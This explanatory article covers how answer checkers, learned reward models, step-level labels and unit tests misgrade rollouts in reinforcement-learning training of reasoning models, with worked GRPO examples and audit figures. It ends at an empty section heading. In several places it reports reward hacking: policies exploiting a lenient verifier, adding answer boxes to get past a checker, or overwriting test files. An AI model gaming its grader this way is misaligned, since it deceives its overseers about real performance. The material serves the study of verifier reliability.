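# How verifiers misjudge reasoning in AI training: exact checkers, learned reward models and step-level labels

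## What does a verifier do in reasoning training, and what counts as an error?

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them largely by trial and error. The model being trained, called the policy, attempts a problem many times, and each attempt is called a rollout. A verifier grades the rollouts, and the training algorithm makes those that passed more likely and those that failed less likely. The verifier can be a short program that compares the final answer with a stored one, or it can be another language model.

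*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a training recipe for open models, introduced the usual name for this arrangement, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier training from human feedback took its reward from a learned model of people's preferences, which RLVR replaces with a checking function. The verifier's verdict is then the policy's only information about right and wrong, so training pushes the policy away from correct solutions that the verifier rejects and towards wrong ones that it accepts.

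### One pass through the training loop

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) includes a problem in which a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The task is to find the numerator. The developers store the reference answer, 14, with the problem.

The policy first samples a group of rollouts for this problem. Sampling is random, so some rollouts reach 14 while others make algebra mistakes. The verifier then gives each rollout a reward, in the simplest case 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The algorithm converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than its group. Finally, it slightly changes the policy's parameters to raise the probability of the text in rollouts with a positive advantage and lower it for the others. The loop then repeats with new problems.

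A verifier can have millions of rollouts to grade in a single training run. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described its reasoning models, reports that one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps. At each step the policy wrote 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems, which comes to about 5.3 million rollouts over the run. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during that training.

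DeepSeek's training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced a year earlier. Its advantage formula is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. Subtracting the mean makes each rollout compete only with other attempts at the same problem, so a success where most attempts fail counts for much more than a success where most attempts succeed. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the groups on a common scale. The older method, PPO, needed a second model of about the policy's own size to estimate how much reward to expect, and GRPO lets the group average do that job. The full update also caps how far one step can move the policy and penalizes drift from an earlier copy of it.

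Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct and the verifier grades all 16 properly. The mean reward is 0.25, and the formula gives each correct rollout an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the verifier instead rejects one of the correct rollouts, that rollout's advantage drops to −0.48, and the update discourages a correct solution. Because basic GRPO gives every token (word fragment) in a rollout the same advantage, the update also discourages each sound line of algebra in that solution.

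When only one of 16 rollouts on a hard problem is correct, that rollout has an advantage of +3.87. If the verifier rejects it, all 16 rewards are zero, so every advantage is zero and the problem adds nothing to the update. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of 58 studies of verifier error, that groups with identical rewards are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes. Some training methods filter such groups out.

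### Three ways to grade the same solution

One rollout for the fraction problem might run:

1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. So 5x = 2(3x − 7).
5. So 5x = 6x − 14.
6. So x = 14.

An answer checker is a fixed program that extracts the final answer, usually from a box specified in the prompt, and tests only whether it equals the reference answer. Here it compares 14 with 14 and accepts the solution without checking lines 1 to 5. *DeepSeek-R1* made rules of this kind the standard choice for large-scale training. It used answer matching for mathematics, test cases for code, and a separate, equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags. DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models in its reasoning training because it had found them open to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward by exploiting the grader's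 mistakes without getting better at the task.

A learned answer verifier is a model that reads the solution and judges whether the final answer is correct. A generative verifier writes out some reasoning before its verdict, while a discriminative one returns only a verdict or a score. Developers often but not always supply the reference answer as well. A grading prompt printed in *$V_1$* (2026) contains only the problem, the solution, and instructions to rate the final answer alone from 1 to 10, using the reasoning only as a guide to whether that answer can be trusted. For the rollout above, the model would have to work out for itself that 14/35 is 2/5.

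Verifiers of this type go back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The OpenAI team sampled 100 solutions to each of several thousand school-level problems, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a model to predict the label. They used the model to pick the best of 100 new solutions at test time, not to train a policy. Selecting solutions this way helped about as much as making the solving model 30 times larger. *DeepSeekMath* later introduced GRPO with learned scores in the training loop, though the algorithm is now associated with fixed rules.

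A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained one at DeepMind on step labels, which are human judgments of whether a single step is correct. Lightman and colleagues then collected 800,000 step labels at OpenAI. Their PRM outputs a probability that each step is correct, and they multiply these probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution with six correct steps, each given a probability of 0.95, scores about 0.74.

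### Counting the errors

A false negative is a correct solution or step that the verifier marks wrong. A false positive is a wrong one that it marks correct. The table uses invented counts for 1,000 rollouts, half of them correct.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 430 | 70 (false negatives) |
| Wrong solution | 4 (false positives) | 496 |

Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, here 430 out of 434, or 99%. Recall is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, here 430 out of 500, or 86%. These proportions are realistic for answer checkers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports precision above 99% and average recall of 86%.

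Precision depends on the policy as well as on the verifier, which matters when comparing published figures. Suppose the verifier's error rates on correct and wrong solutions stay the same, but the problems are harder and the policy gets only 50 of the 1,000 rollouts right. On average, the verifier then accepts 43 correct solutions and 7.6 wrong ones. Recall is still 86%, but precision drops to about 85%.

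### Correct answer or correct reasoning

All of these counts depend on a definition of "correct". If line 5 of the rollout were changed to 5x = 6x − 7, an ordinary slip in expanding the bracket, and line 6 were still x = 14, the answer would be right, but line 5 would be wrong and line 6 would not follow from it. An answer checker would accept this solution, while a well-trained PRM would mark it down at line 5.

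Gupta and Joshi define errors against the reward that the designer intends, so when a checker accepts a solution that a PRM rejects, which one is wrong depends on the designer's target. The PRM has produced a false negative if the target is a correct final answer, but the checker has produced a false positive if the target is valid reasoning. When a solution is sound throughout and the checker rejects it because it misreads the last line, that is a false negative under either target.

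Models with similar final-answer errors can differ in how often their reasoning contains mistakes. Uesato and colleagues measured final-answer error, the share of problems a model gets wrong, and trace error, the share of right-answer solutions in which human annotators found at least one wrong step. A model trained with final-answer rewards had a final-answer error of 23.5% and a trace error of 19.8%. For a model trained to imitate human-written solutions, the figures were 22.3% and 11.4%, respectively. The size of the trace-error gap is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. Counting only errors that both annotators marked gives trace errors of 7.9% and 4.8%, while counting errors that either marked gives 31.7% and 18.0%.

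A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified such cases from a small model trained with rewards for correct final answers. One of their examples reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the two sixes. Another finds x = −5 when the true value is 5, but still gets the right answer because the question asks for |x|. In 21 of the 131 flaws they counted, the right expression appeared after steps that did not lead to it. They suspect the model recalled these answers from memory. When they made the model answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with these unexplained jumps, compared with 63% for the other flawed solutions.

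The largest group in their count, with 34 cases, was much milder. It consisted of operations such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero, where the check would have passed. Many teachers would overlook this. So a designer who chooses reasoning as the target still has to decide how strict to be, and research teams have made different choices. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators for the first *major* mistake. Lightman and colleagues allowed a neutral label for steps that are technically valid but misleading or unhelpful, which let them wait until test time to decide how to treat those steps.

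The final answer remains the common target mostly because it is cheap to check. Lightman and colleagues could grade answers automatically but had to pay people to label steps. Proofs often have no final answer to compare, so in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade whole proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, using scores from mathematicians. Rewarding this verifier for its scores had the same problem as rewarding final answers, because it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while citing flaws that were not there. They trained a second model to check whether the cited flaws were real, and its average quality rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

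### Where errors enter the loop

Once the target is settled, errors can still enter at four points: the reference answer, the extraction of the policy's answer, the verifier's judgment, and the policy's response to the verifier.

If the answer key for the fraction problem mistakenly contained the denominator, 35, a flawless comparison would reject every correct rollout and accept any that reported 35. Keys can also be incomplete, as when a question has two valid answers and the key contains only one. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to build deliberately bad labels. Of those answers, 16.4% were actually right and had been marked wrong because the key was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

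A checker can corrupt an answer while extracting it, before comparing it with the reference. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes tests of several answer checkers, one of which lost exponents during parsing, so that a² became a. The team dropped that checker and another that sometimes stalled. The report also warns that parsing can alter the reference answer, so that the checker compares the policy's answer with the wrong expression. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls answer matching "simple but brittle", because a model may solve the problem but format the result in an unexpected way.

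The judgment can be wrong even when the verifier receives both answers intact. Huang and colleagues give the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which a fixed rule may treat as different because it doesn't account for units. Most of the risk with a learned answer verifier is in this judgment, and a PRM can misjudge at every step.

The policy changes during training, while the verifier usually stays the same. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random errors from systematic ones. With random errors, the verifier misjudges correct solutions, or wrong ones, with a fixed probability regardless of their content. A systematic error depends on some feature of the problem or the solution, such as a keyword or an output format, and a policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature. In one of the paper's experiments, the verifier wrongly accepted answers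 that were only close to the right number. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave, so error counts from before training would have been badly out of date.

Gupta and Joshi define this fourth point more narrowly, as access that lets the policy alter the verifier or its surroundings, for example by overwriting a test file. The broader reading seems better, since a policy can exploit a grader that it cannot alter. Selecting among solutions can exploit a verifier even without training. When Cobbe and colleagues let their verifier choose from more and more solutions, results improved up to about 400 solutions and then got worse. They attributed the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier happened to rate highly.

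This kind of drift doesn't show up in the training reward, because the faulty verifier computes that reward. Egashira and colleagues therefore also track an oracle reward, which is the reward a trusted grader would give the same rollouts. They worked with sums of decimal numbers, where a program can easily compute the true answer. For most tasks people care about, a trusted grader is impractical to run on every rollout or does not exist.

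## Why do exact answer checkers reject correct answers?

Most answer checkers extract the policy's answer, normalize its spelling, parse it into a mathematical object, and compare that object with the reference. A correct answer can fail at any of these four stages.

### From solution to verdict

Extraction only works if the policy marks its answer in the format the program searches for. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math*, a checker for competition mathematics from a widely used machine learning library, searches for the answer between a pair of answer tags. A correct answer between the tags earns 1, a wrong one earns 0.1 for following the format, and a response without the tags earns 0. So a policy that solves the fraction problem and puts the correct answer, 14, in a box earns less than one that puts the wrong answer, 15, between the tags, even though the program extracts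 the reference answer from a box. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 percentage points.

Normalization removes differences that carry no meaning, such as spaces. PyTorch's program compares answers with Math-Verify, an open library from Hugging Face, if it is installed. If Math-Verify is missing or crashes, the program deletes spaces, commas, dollar signs and a few layout commands, and then compares the two strings. It doesn't delete full stops, so it rejects "14." when the reference is "14". Deleting commas can also make it accept wrong answers. If a problem has two solutions, 1 and 3, the reference "1,3" becomes "13", and the string comparison would accept the answer 13.

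Parsing turns the cleaned text into something a program can calculate with. Suppose the reference answer is 2/5 and the policy answers 14/35. The strings differ, so the checker has to recognize both as fractions and compare their values. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four checkers on 2,062 unreduced fractions. One accepted all of them, two rejected all of them (neither is described as handling such fractions), and the fourth crashed every time.

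An exact checker can compare two answers as strings, numbers or symbolic expressions. String comparison is sensitive to order. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the answer is a collection of four number pairs. The policy found all four but listed them in a different order from the reference, so the strings differ. Numerical comparison recognizes 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, but it reduces "3 hours" and "180 minutes" to 3 and 180 unless someone has programmed the conversion. Symbolic comparison typically subtracts one expression from the other and tests whether the difference simplifies to zero. This handles rearranged algebra, but only in notation that the parser supports. In one rejected answer that Huang and colleagues print, the policy wrote n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, which for every n equals the reference, $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose 4 things from n.

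Whether two answers match can depend on the question. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) point out in *AutoVerifier* that 1 + 3.14 is wrong if the problem requires the exact value 1 + π, but acceptable if it requires a rounded number. Similarly, 45° matches π/4 if the question asks for an angle. The comparison function in PyTorch's program receives only the two answers, not the question, so better algebra could not make it judge 1 + 3.14 correctly in both the exact and the rounded case.

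### Recall on real solutions

Huang and colleagues measured how often exact checkers reject correct answers. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and collected 8,000 solutions from models of different strength. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled whether each final answer matched the reference. Two people checked 1,000 such labels and nearly always agreed with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.93).

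The team compared three checkers on solutions from one strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The checker from Verl, a training library, mostly matches strings. Qwen-Math's checker and Math-Verify can also interpret LaTeX, the markup language models use for formulas. The table gives each checker's recall and includes a later test on science questions from fields such as physics and finance.

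| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

All three checkers had a precision of about 99% or higher on the mathematics sets. But the average recall of 86% quoted earlier is for Verl's string matcher alone, as is the low of 78% on Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four sets for the checkers. The two checkers that interpret LaTeX averaged 92% and 93%, so a developer could roughly halve the false negatives by switching programs. The choice of checker matters even more on science questions, where recall ranged from 35% to 58%, so even the best checker rejected 42% of the correct answers.

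Recall was also lower on solutions from stronger models. With Math-Verify as the checker, it averaged 92% for two models that reason at length and was higher for two weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to problems with complicated answers, which only the stronger models solve and which a fixed program tends to misread.

In a hypothetical example, a checker accepts 98% of correct answers that are plain numbers and 80% of those that are long expressions. Its recall is 96% for a weak policy that solves 80 problems with plain answers and 10 with long ones. For a stronger policy that solves 95 and 70, recall falls to 90%, and the same checker rejects about 16 correct solutions instead of 4. This explanation fits the low recall on Skywork-OR1, but the comparison between models does not hold the set of solved problems fixed, so it can't rule out that stronger models also write the same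 answers in less expected ways.

### Rewriting answers that are known to be correct

Huang and colleagues needed a model to decide which answers were right. Xin avoided this by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a full stop or a line break, so any rejection is a false negative. Other rewrites change the value, for instance by adding 1, so any acceptance is a false positive. The audit used 43 rewriting rules and 4,990 reference answers to collect 307,420 verdicts from four checkers.

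Two of the checkers are configurations of Math-Verify, one set to look for LaTeX and the other for plain expressions. The third, based on DeepSeekMath's code, cleans up strings. The fourth tries string equality first, then numerical equality within a tolerance, then symbolic equality using the algebra library SymPy.

Xin scored each checker only on the forms of answer it is meant to handle, and the checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent rewrites in those forms. The inputs were not quite identical, although the paper describes them that way, because Xin left out 2,696 rewrites when scoring the string normalizer and 8,313 when scoring the plain-expression configuration. Xin reports those cases separately, and the last column below adds them back so that all four checkers are compared on the same 31,266 rewrites.

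| Checker | Accepted, claimed forms only | Returned a verdict | Accepted, all rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer | 95.2% | 100% | about 87% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | about 42% |

About 2,000 of the reference answers are synthetic, because sets and intervals are rare in real datasets. Without them, the string normalizer loses its lead, but the gap between the best and worst checkers widens slightly, with acceptance on claimed forms ranging from 57.5% to 88.3%. Two configurations of Math-Verify, the same library with different settings, disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, which may be the most practical result. If a paper names Math-Verify without its settings, readers are missing information that can decide half the verdicts. Xin recommends also reporting the version and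 the extraction settings.

The audit counts crashes separately from rejections. The cascade returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites but accepted every equivalent rewrite it did judge, so its parser needs repair rather than its algebra. Crashes must also be kept separate when measuring false positives, because a checker that crashes on a wrong answer hasn't correctly rejected it. In training, the effect of a crash depends on the surrounding code. PyTorch's program compares strings when Math-Verify crashes, and 14/35 would not match 2/5.

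Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration and 74.1% in its plain-expression configuration. For example, both configurations accepted ½ written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected it when a full stop followed. Xin concludes that untidy strings are the main problem, whereas Hugging Face had suggested in an earlier guide that it was the difficulty of parsing LaTeX.

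That conclusion depends on the mix of rewrites in the test. Whitespace and punctuation changes account for 15,704 of the 31,266 rewrites, or half. The LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2% of these changes, but it also rejected 37.5% of the rewritten sets, of which there were only 634. A test with more sets and fewer full stops would have led to a different conclusion about the cause. Xin acknowledges that real outputs do not contain these variants in equal proportions. The audit also involved no training, so it can't show whether a policy would learn to leave out the full stop. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned something similar, adding an answer box to get past Math-Verify.

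Three of the checkers rejected every answer that was off by one. The cascade accepted some of them because of its relative tolerance of 0.0001, which means that it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by at most 0.01% of the reference. For a reference of 10,000 and an answer of 10,001,

$$\frac{|10{,}001 - 10{,}000|}{10{,}000} = 0.0001,$$

which is just within the tolerance. With a reference of 5,000, an error of 1 is 0.0002 of the reference, and the cascade rejects it. With a reference of 1,000,000 it would accept anything within 100 either way. In the audit it accepted none of the off-by-one answers when the reference was below 10,000 and all of them from there up.

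The overall rate of 16.0% is therefore only the share of large numbers in the test (206 out of 1,287). Developers add tolerances to avoid rejecting rounded decimals. But in a counting problem, an off-by-one answer is usually a real mistake, and the checker rewards it because of the tolerance. Requiring exact equality whenever the reference answer is a whole number would remove this error.

### What real rejections contain

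Xu and colleagues estimated that 38.5% of the boxed answers rejected by Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker common in training code, were correct. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model write four solutions to each problem in Big-Math-RL-Verified, a dataset of more than 250,000 problems. Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 solutions that had a boxed answer, and two language models then graded these again. The team counted a solution as a false negative only if both models judged it correct, and 87,000 met that standard. The team read 200 of the 87,000 and disagreed with the models about one.

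The paper's abstract gives this as the share of all "model-generated responses" that are false negatives. According to the body of the paper, it is the share of rejected responses only, and Gupta and Joshi report it that way. With four solutions to each of 250,000 problems, the false negatives come to about 9% of all solutions. If nearly all the solutions Prime Verifier accepted were correct, it rejected roughly 10% of the correct ones, which is close to what Huang and colleagues found for similar programs. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the audit left out solutions without a box, and some of those must have been correct.

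The share of rejections that are mistakes depends, like precision, on the policy as well as the checker. In the earlier example of 1,000 rollouts, half of them correct, 70 of the 566 rejections were mistakes, or 12%. If the policy got 900 right and the checker's error rates stayed the same, the checker would reject 126 correct solutions and about 99 wrong ones, so 56% of its rejections would be mistakes. A figure like 38.5% would therefore keep rising as models improve, even if the checker's recall stayed the same.

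Xu and colleagues also tracked errors while they trained two models on 5,000 difficult problems. On average, about 20% of the rollouts at each step were false negatives. By the end of training, 46.7% of problems for one model and 50.5% for the other had produced at least one false negative. The team suggests that errors build up because the policy explores new answer formats. But the shares of affected problems are running totals, which would have risen even at a constant error rate. The 20% average is more informative, though it applies to problems selected for difficulty.

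The causes look different from those in Xin's audit. The most common was ordinary language in the policy's answer or the reference. In one example, the reference was "Any odd number of participants" and the policy answered "odd". In another, the reference was 16,3,1,1 and the policy wrote w=16, d=3, a=1, b=1. Formatting was the second most common cause, and differences in notation, such as between k < −5 and the interval (−∞, −5), were the third.

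The two audits conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different kinds of answers. Xin rewrote reference answers by rule, and set aside rewrites that add words such as "The answer is", because not every checker is designed to handle them. Xu and colleagues used answers that a model wrote. Their ranking is the better guide to training, at least for this checker and dataset, although they relied on a language model to sort the cases. A few of their categories are also debatable, because they include answers that a strict examiner might well mark wrong, such as 1.3% for 1.27% and 85.71 for 600/7.

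### When the reference is at fault

Wrong or incomplete reference answers also cause checkers to reject correct answers. Huang and colleagues' recall figures exclude these errors because GPT-4o labeled answers in their study by whether they agreed with the reference.

Gupta and Joshi take their figure of 16.4% from *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026), a study of deliberately bad labels. Earlier researchers had built these labels from a small model's rejected answers. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of the answers and found that 8 were correct.

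To find the rest, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, list every valid answer to each problem. They used Math-Verify to compare the supposedly wrong answers with these lists, then had GPT-5 look for matches that Math-Verify had missed. They read 100 random cases, added GPT-5's mistakes to its instructions, and repeated the process until a fresh sample of 100 contained no errors. GPT-5 Pro found incomplete references for 9.0% of the dataset. Because of incomplete references and failed equivalence checks, Zhu and Kang discarded 16.4% of the dataset, leaving 12,769 problems.

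The 16.4% is far below the 8 in 20 (40%) in the sample that prompted the search. A sample of 20 is small, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap that big, so the procedure may have missed some correct answers. Zhu and Kang themselves describe the share as "at least 16%". Like Xu and colleagues' 38.5%, the 16.4% is a share of rejected answers, not of all answers.

Error rates can be much higher in other kinds of data. Zhu and Kang also checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs English questions with database queries, and had to correct 372 (62%). They chose BIRD because earlier studies had found many errors in it, so this rate isn't typical, but it shows that references written by people need checking too.

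### Repairs to the checker and its data

Zhu and Kang regard errors in the checker as "often fixable engineering issues" and faulty references as the more lasting obstacle. That seems right for full stops and line breaks. If Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration had handled every whitespace and punctuation rewrite in Xin's audit, its acceptance rate would have risen from 79.9% to 98.6%. Better software has already changed published results. Hugging Face found that the old mathematics scoring on its public ranking was faulty, and used Math-Verify to re-evaluate all 3,751 models (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025).

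The gain shrinks once answers become more varied. On four benchmarks that include scientific questions, Zhao and colleagues found that Math-Verify was right in 65.8% of cases on average, against 57.4% for a test of whether the strings are identical. On one benchmark it did slightly worse than the identical-string test. Accuracy counts both false negatives and false positives, so these figures can't be compared directly with the recall figures above. Still, they suggest that a general mathematics library has limited success with such answers.

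Zhao and colleagues automate the process of adding rules, which could also be done by hand. Their system runs a checker on 5,000 labelled examples, groups recurring errors, and drafts a rule for each group. It tests each draft against counterexamples that look similar but differ in, say, the unit or the endpoint of an interval. A rule becomes code only if it makes no new mistakes on the 5,000 examples. Rules can also abstain, in which case a language model decides.

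The coded rules raised average accuracy from 91.3% to 93.1% and settled about a third of the cases without the language model. Testing on counterexamples is a sensible way to catch a fix like the cascade's tolerance, which corrects one error and introduces another. But it catches only the mistakes that the examples contain. The tolerance would have passed if the examples had included no whole-number answers of 10,000 or more.

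Reference answers have to be repaired separately. Zhu and Kang's procedure would also work for building a clean training set if the answers it adds were checked more strictly. They wanted to remove correct answers from a set of wrong ones, so if GPT-5 Pro listed too many answers as valid, they lost only a few usable problems. In a normal training set, each answer wrongly listed as valid would become a false positive that the checker accepts every time.

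The remaining option is to keep the checker and choose problems that suit it. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that the benchmark FrontierMath does this by including only problems whose answers are numbers or objects that SymPy can represent, but argues that this narrows the range of problems and leaves the benchmark sensitive to small errors of format or syntax. Checkers also still make some errors on datasets with simple answers. Xu and colleagues use DeepScaleR as their example of easily checked problems, but Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify rejected 6% of the correct answers to problems from it.

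Xu and colleagues also tested what a model loses by training only on easily checked problems. Using Prime Verifier as the checker for both, they trained one copy of a model on 5,000 easily checked problems from DeepScaleR and another on 5,000 problems from Big-Math that were prone to false negatives. They then tested both copies on 250 problems with awkward answers, graded by a language model. The DeepScaleR copy scored 53.0% and the Big-Math copy 58.6%. With a second, more math-focused model, the scores were 55.8% and 62.7%. The models therefore learned more about awkward answers from the harder-to-check problems, even though the checker wrongly rejected many correct solutions during training.

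On MATH the choice made little difference. The first model scored 72.6% against 72.4%, and the second scored 78.0% against 79.8%. The losses on awkward answers were about 14 and 17 problems out of 250, and half of those 250 came from Big-Math, which favours the policies trained on it. The team had also picked the Big-Math problems for difficulty and the DeepScaleR problems at random, so answer format may explain only part of the gap.

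## What do unit tests and proof checkers miss or wrongly reject?

The fraction problem has one right answer, so a checker only has to read both answers correctly and compare them. Programs are harder to check because they have to behave correctly on every input the task allows, often infinitely many, and a checker can only run them on a few. Developers choose these inputs and record the expected outputs, and each pair is called a unit test. In training, a model is usually rewarded only if its program passes all the tests.

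A test suite checks only a sample of the behaviour a task requires, so a wrong program passes if its mistakes fall outside that sample. Gupta and Joshi conclude that tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs, whereas answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Their conclusion about tests fits short exercises, but tests from real software projects also reject many correct programs.

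### One function, two wrong verdicts

Suppose the task is to write a function that removes the duplicates from a list of numbers, and the suite has three tests.

| Input | Expected output |
|---|---|
| [1, 1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| [5, 5] | [5] |
| [3, 3, 1] | [3, 1] |

One rollout drops a number only if it equals the number just before it:

```python
def unique(items):
    result = []
    for i in range(len(items)):
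        if i == 0 or items[i] != items[i - 1]:
            result.append(items[i])
    return result
```

This code passes all three tests because the duplicates in them happen to be adjacent. But it returns [1, 2, 1] unchanged, so the pass is a false positive.

Another rollout uses a Python set, which holds each value only once:

```python
def unique(items):
    return sorted(set(items))
```

This removes every duplicate but also sorts the result, so it returns [1, 3] on the third test and fails. The failure is a false negative because the task didn't specify an order. The expected outputs came from running the developer's own solution, which happened to keep the original order.

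Adding the input [1, 2, 1] would catch the first program. But if the developer generates a hundred more expected outputs from the same solution, the second program will fail more tests. To accept the second program, the developer has to ignore order when comparing outputs. If the task instead stated that order matters, the rejection would be fair.

### Training on three tests or a hundred

MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has about three tests per task. MBPP+ extends it with about 105 automatically generated tests per task. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used both suites to measure how much weak tests harm a policy, after preregistering the design and main criterion.

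Zhang used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, and five used only the extra tests. Both groups of runs had the same tasks, random seeds and number of training steps (400). Zhang then used extra tests to grade every trained model on 292 other tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from a similar collection, HumanEval.

The models rewarded by the original, weak tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On the held-out tasks they scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 1.5 points, and the whole interval fell within that limit. The limit was generous, though, because training itself added only 1.6 to 2.9 points. A loss of 0.74 points would be between a quarter and a half of that gain.

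The small effect makes sense given how GRPO works. When a group contains both a correct program and a wrong one that passes, both get the same advantage, so the update doesn't favour the wrong one. The update favours wrong programs only when all the passing programs are wrong, which, according to the extra tests, happened in about 12% of the groups with any passing program. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake, and the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed near 15% throughout. That share didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other small models either, although for one of them a modest rise could easily have gone undetected.

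Failing the extra tests does not prove that a program is wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, and found that 1,342 of them (47.57%) were wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests. In one task, the program must find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution has a bug, so 48 of the 102 extra tests have wrong expected outputs. For "Aaa", the expected output is 0 instead of 1. In another task, the program must check whether the brackets in an expression balance. The task description doesn't specify what to return for an empty string, but the extra tests include one, and 60 programs failed only that test.

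The 47.57% is uncertain. Zhang's first set of rules for judging the programs gave 68.84%, later versions lowered it, and the final confidence interval runs from 36% to 61%. Still, a large share of the supposed false positives were not real mistakes. Zhang treats the 8.37 points as inflation caused by the original tests, but part of that gap must come from extra tests withholding reward from correct programs. Bad reference solutions also occur outside MBPP, and Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of HumanEval's.

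### Tests tied to one fix

Training tasks for coding agents often come from software projects on GitHub. The policy receives a project's code and an issue, which describes a bug or a missing feature, and writes a patch to resolve it. Hidden tests then decide the reward. The developers who originally resolved the issue wrote these tests with their own fix in mind. Before adding a task to a collection, curators typically check only that the original code fails the tests and the developers' fix passes. Neither check shows whether a different correct fix would pass.

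In SWE-Gym, a collection of such tasks, 55% have a test that rejects correct fixes, according to *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Two language models compared every check in the tests with the issue. Where either suspected a problem, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected a fix that the model judged reasonable, which happened in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks.

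In one of these tasks, the issue calls for a warning when users rely on an outdated feature, but doesn't specify the wording. The hidden test accepts only the developers' exact sentence. In one training group, all eight rollouts added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, while four others failed only this test. The update therefore favoured matching an unseen sentence, perhaps from memory, over resolving the issue.

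The 55% depends on what the models considered reasonable. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the suspect checks without seeing the verdicts and agreed in 33 cases that neither the issue nor the code settled what the test required, so the true rate may be somewhat lower. The same tests also let many wrong patches through. Of 1,854 distinct passing patches, 26.1% were wrong, even though the team counted a patch as wrong only if running it showed that it broke something that had worked before.

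Flawed tests also make some tasks look harder than they are. Of the tasks the base model failed in all eight attempts, 74% had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it solved in some attempts but not all. Developers who treat a pass rate of zero as a sign of difficulty will therefore often be misled by a faulty test.

Language models can easily write new tests, but many of those tests are also wrong. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) ran model-written tests on fixes already known to be correct, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) wrongly rejected the fix. The causes included wrong import paths and checks that required the opposite of a function's documented behaviour. These tests covered only 11 tasks, so the exact rate may not carry over to other projects. The audit also found that test suites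 in several public coding environments accept some wrong patches.

### Extending and auditing test suites

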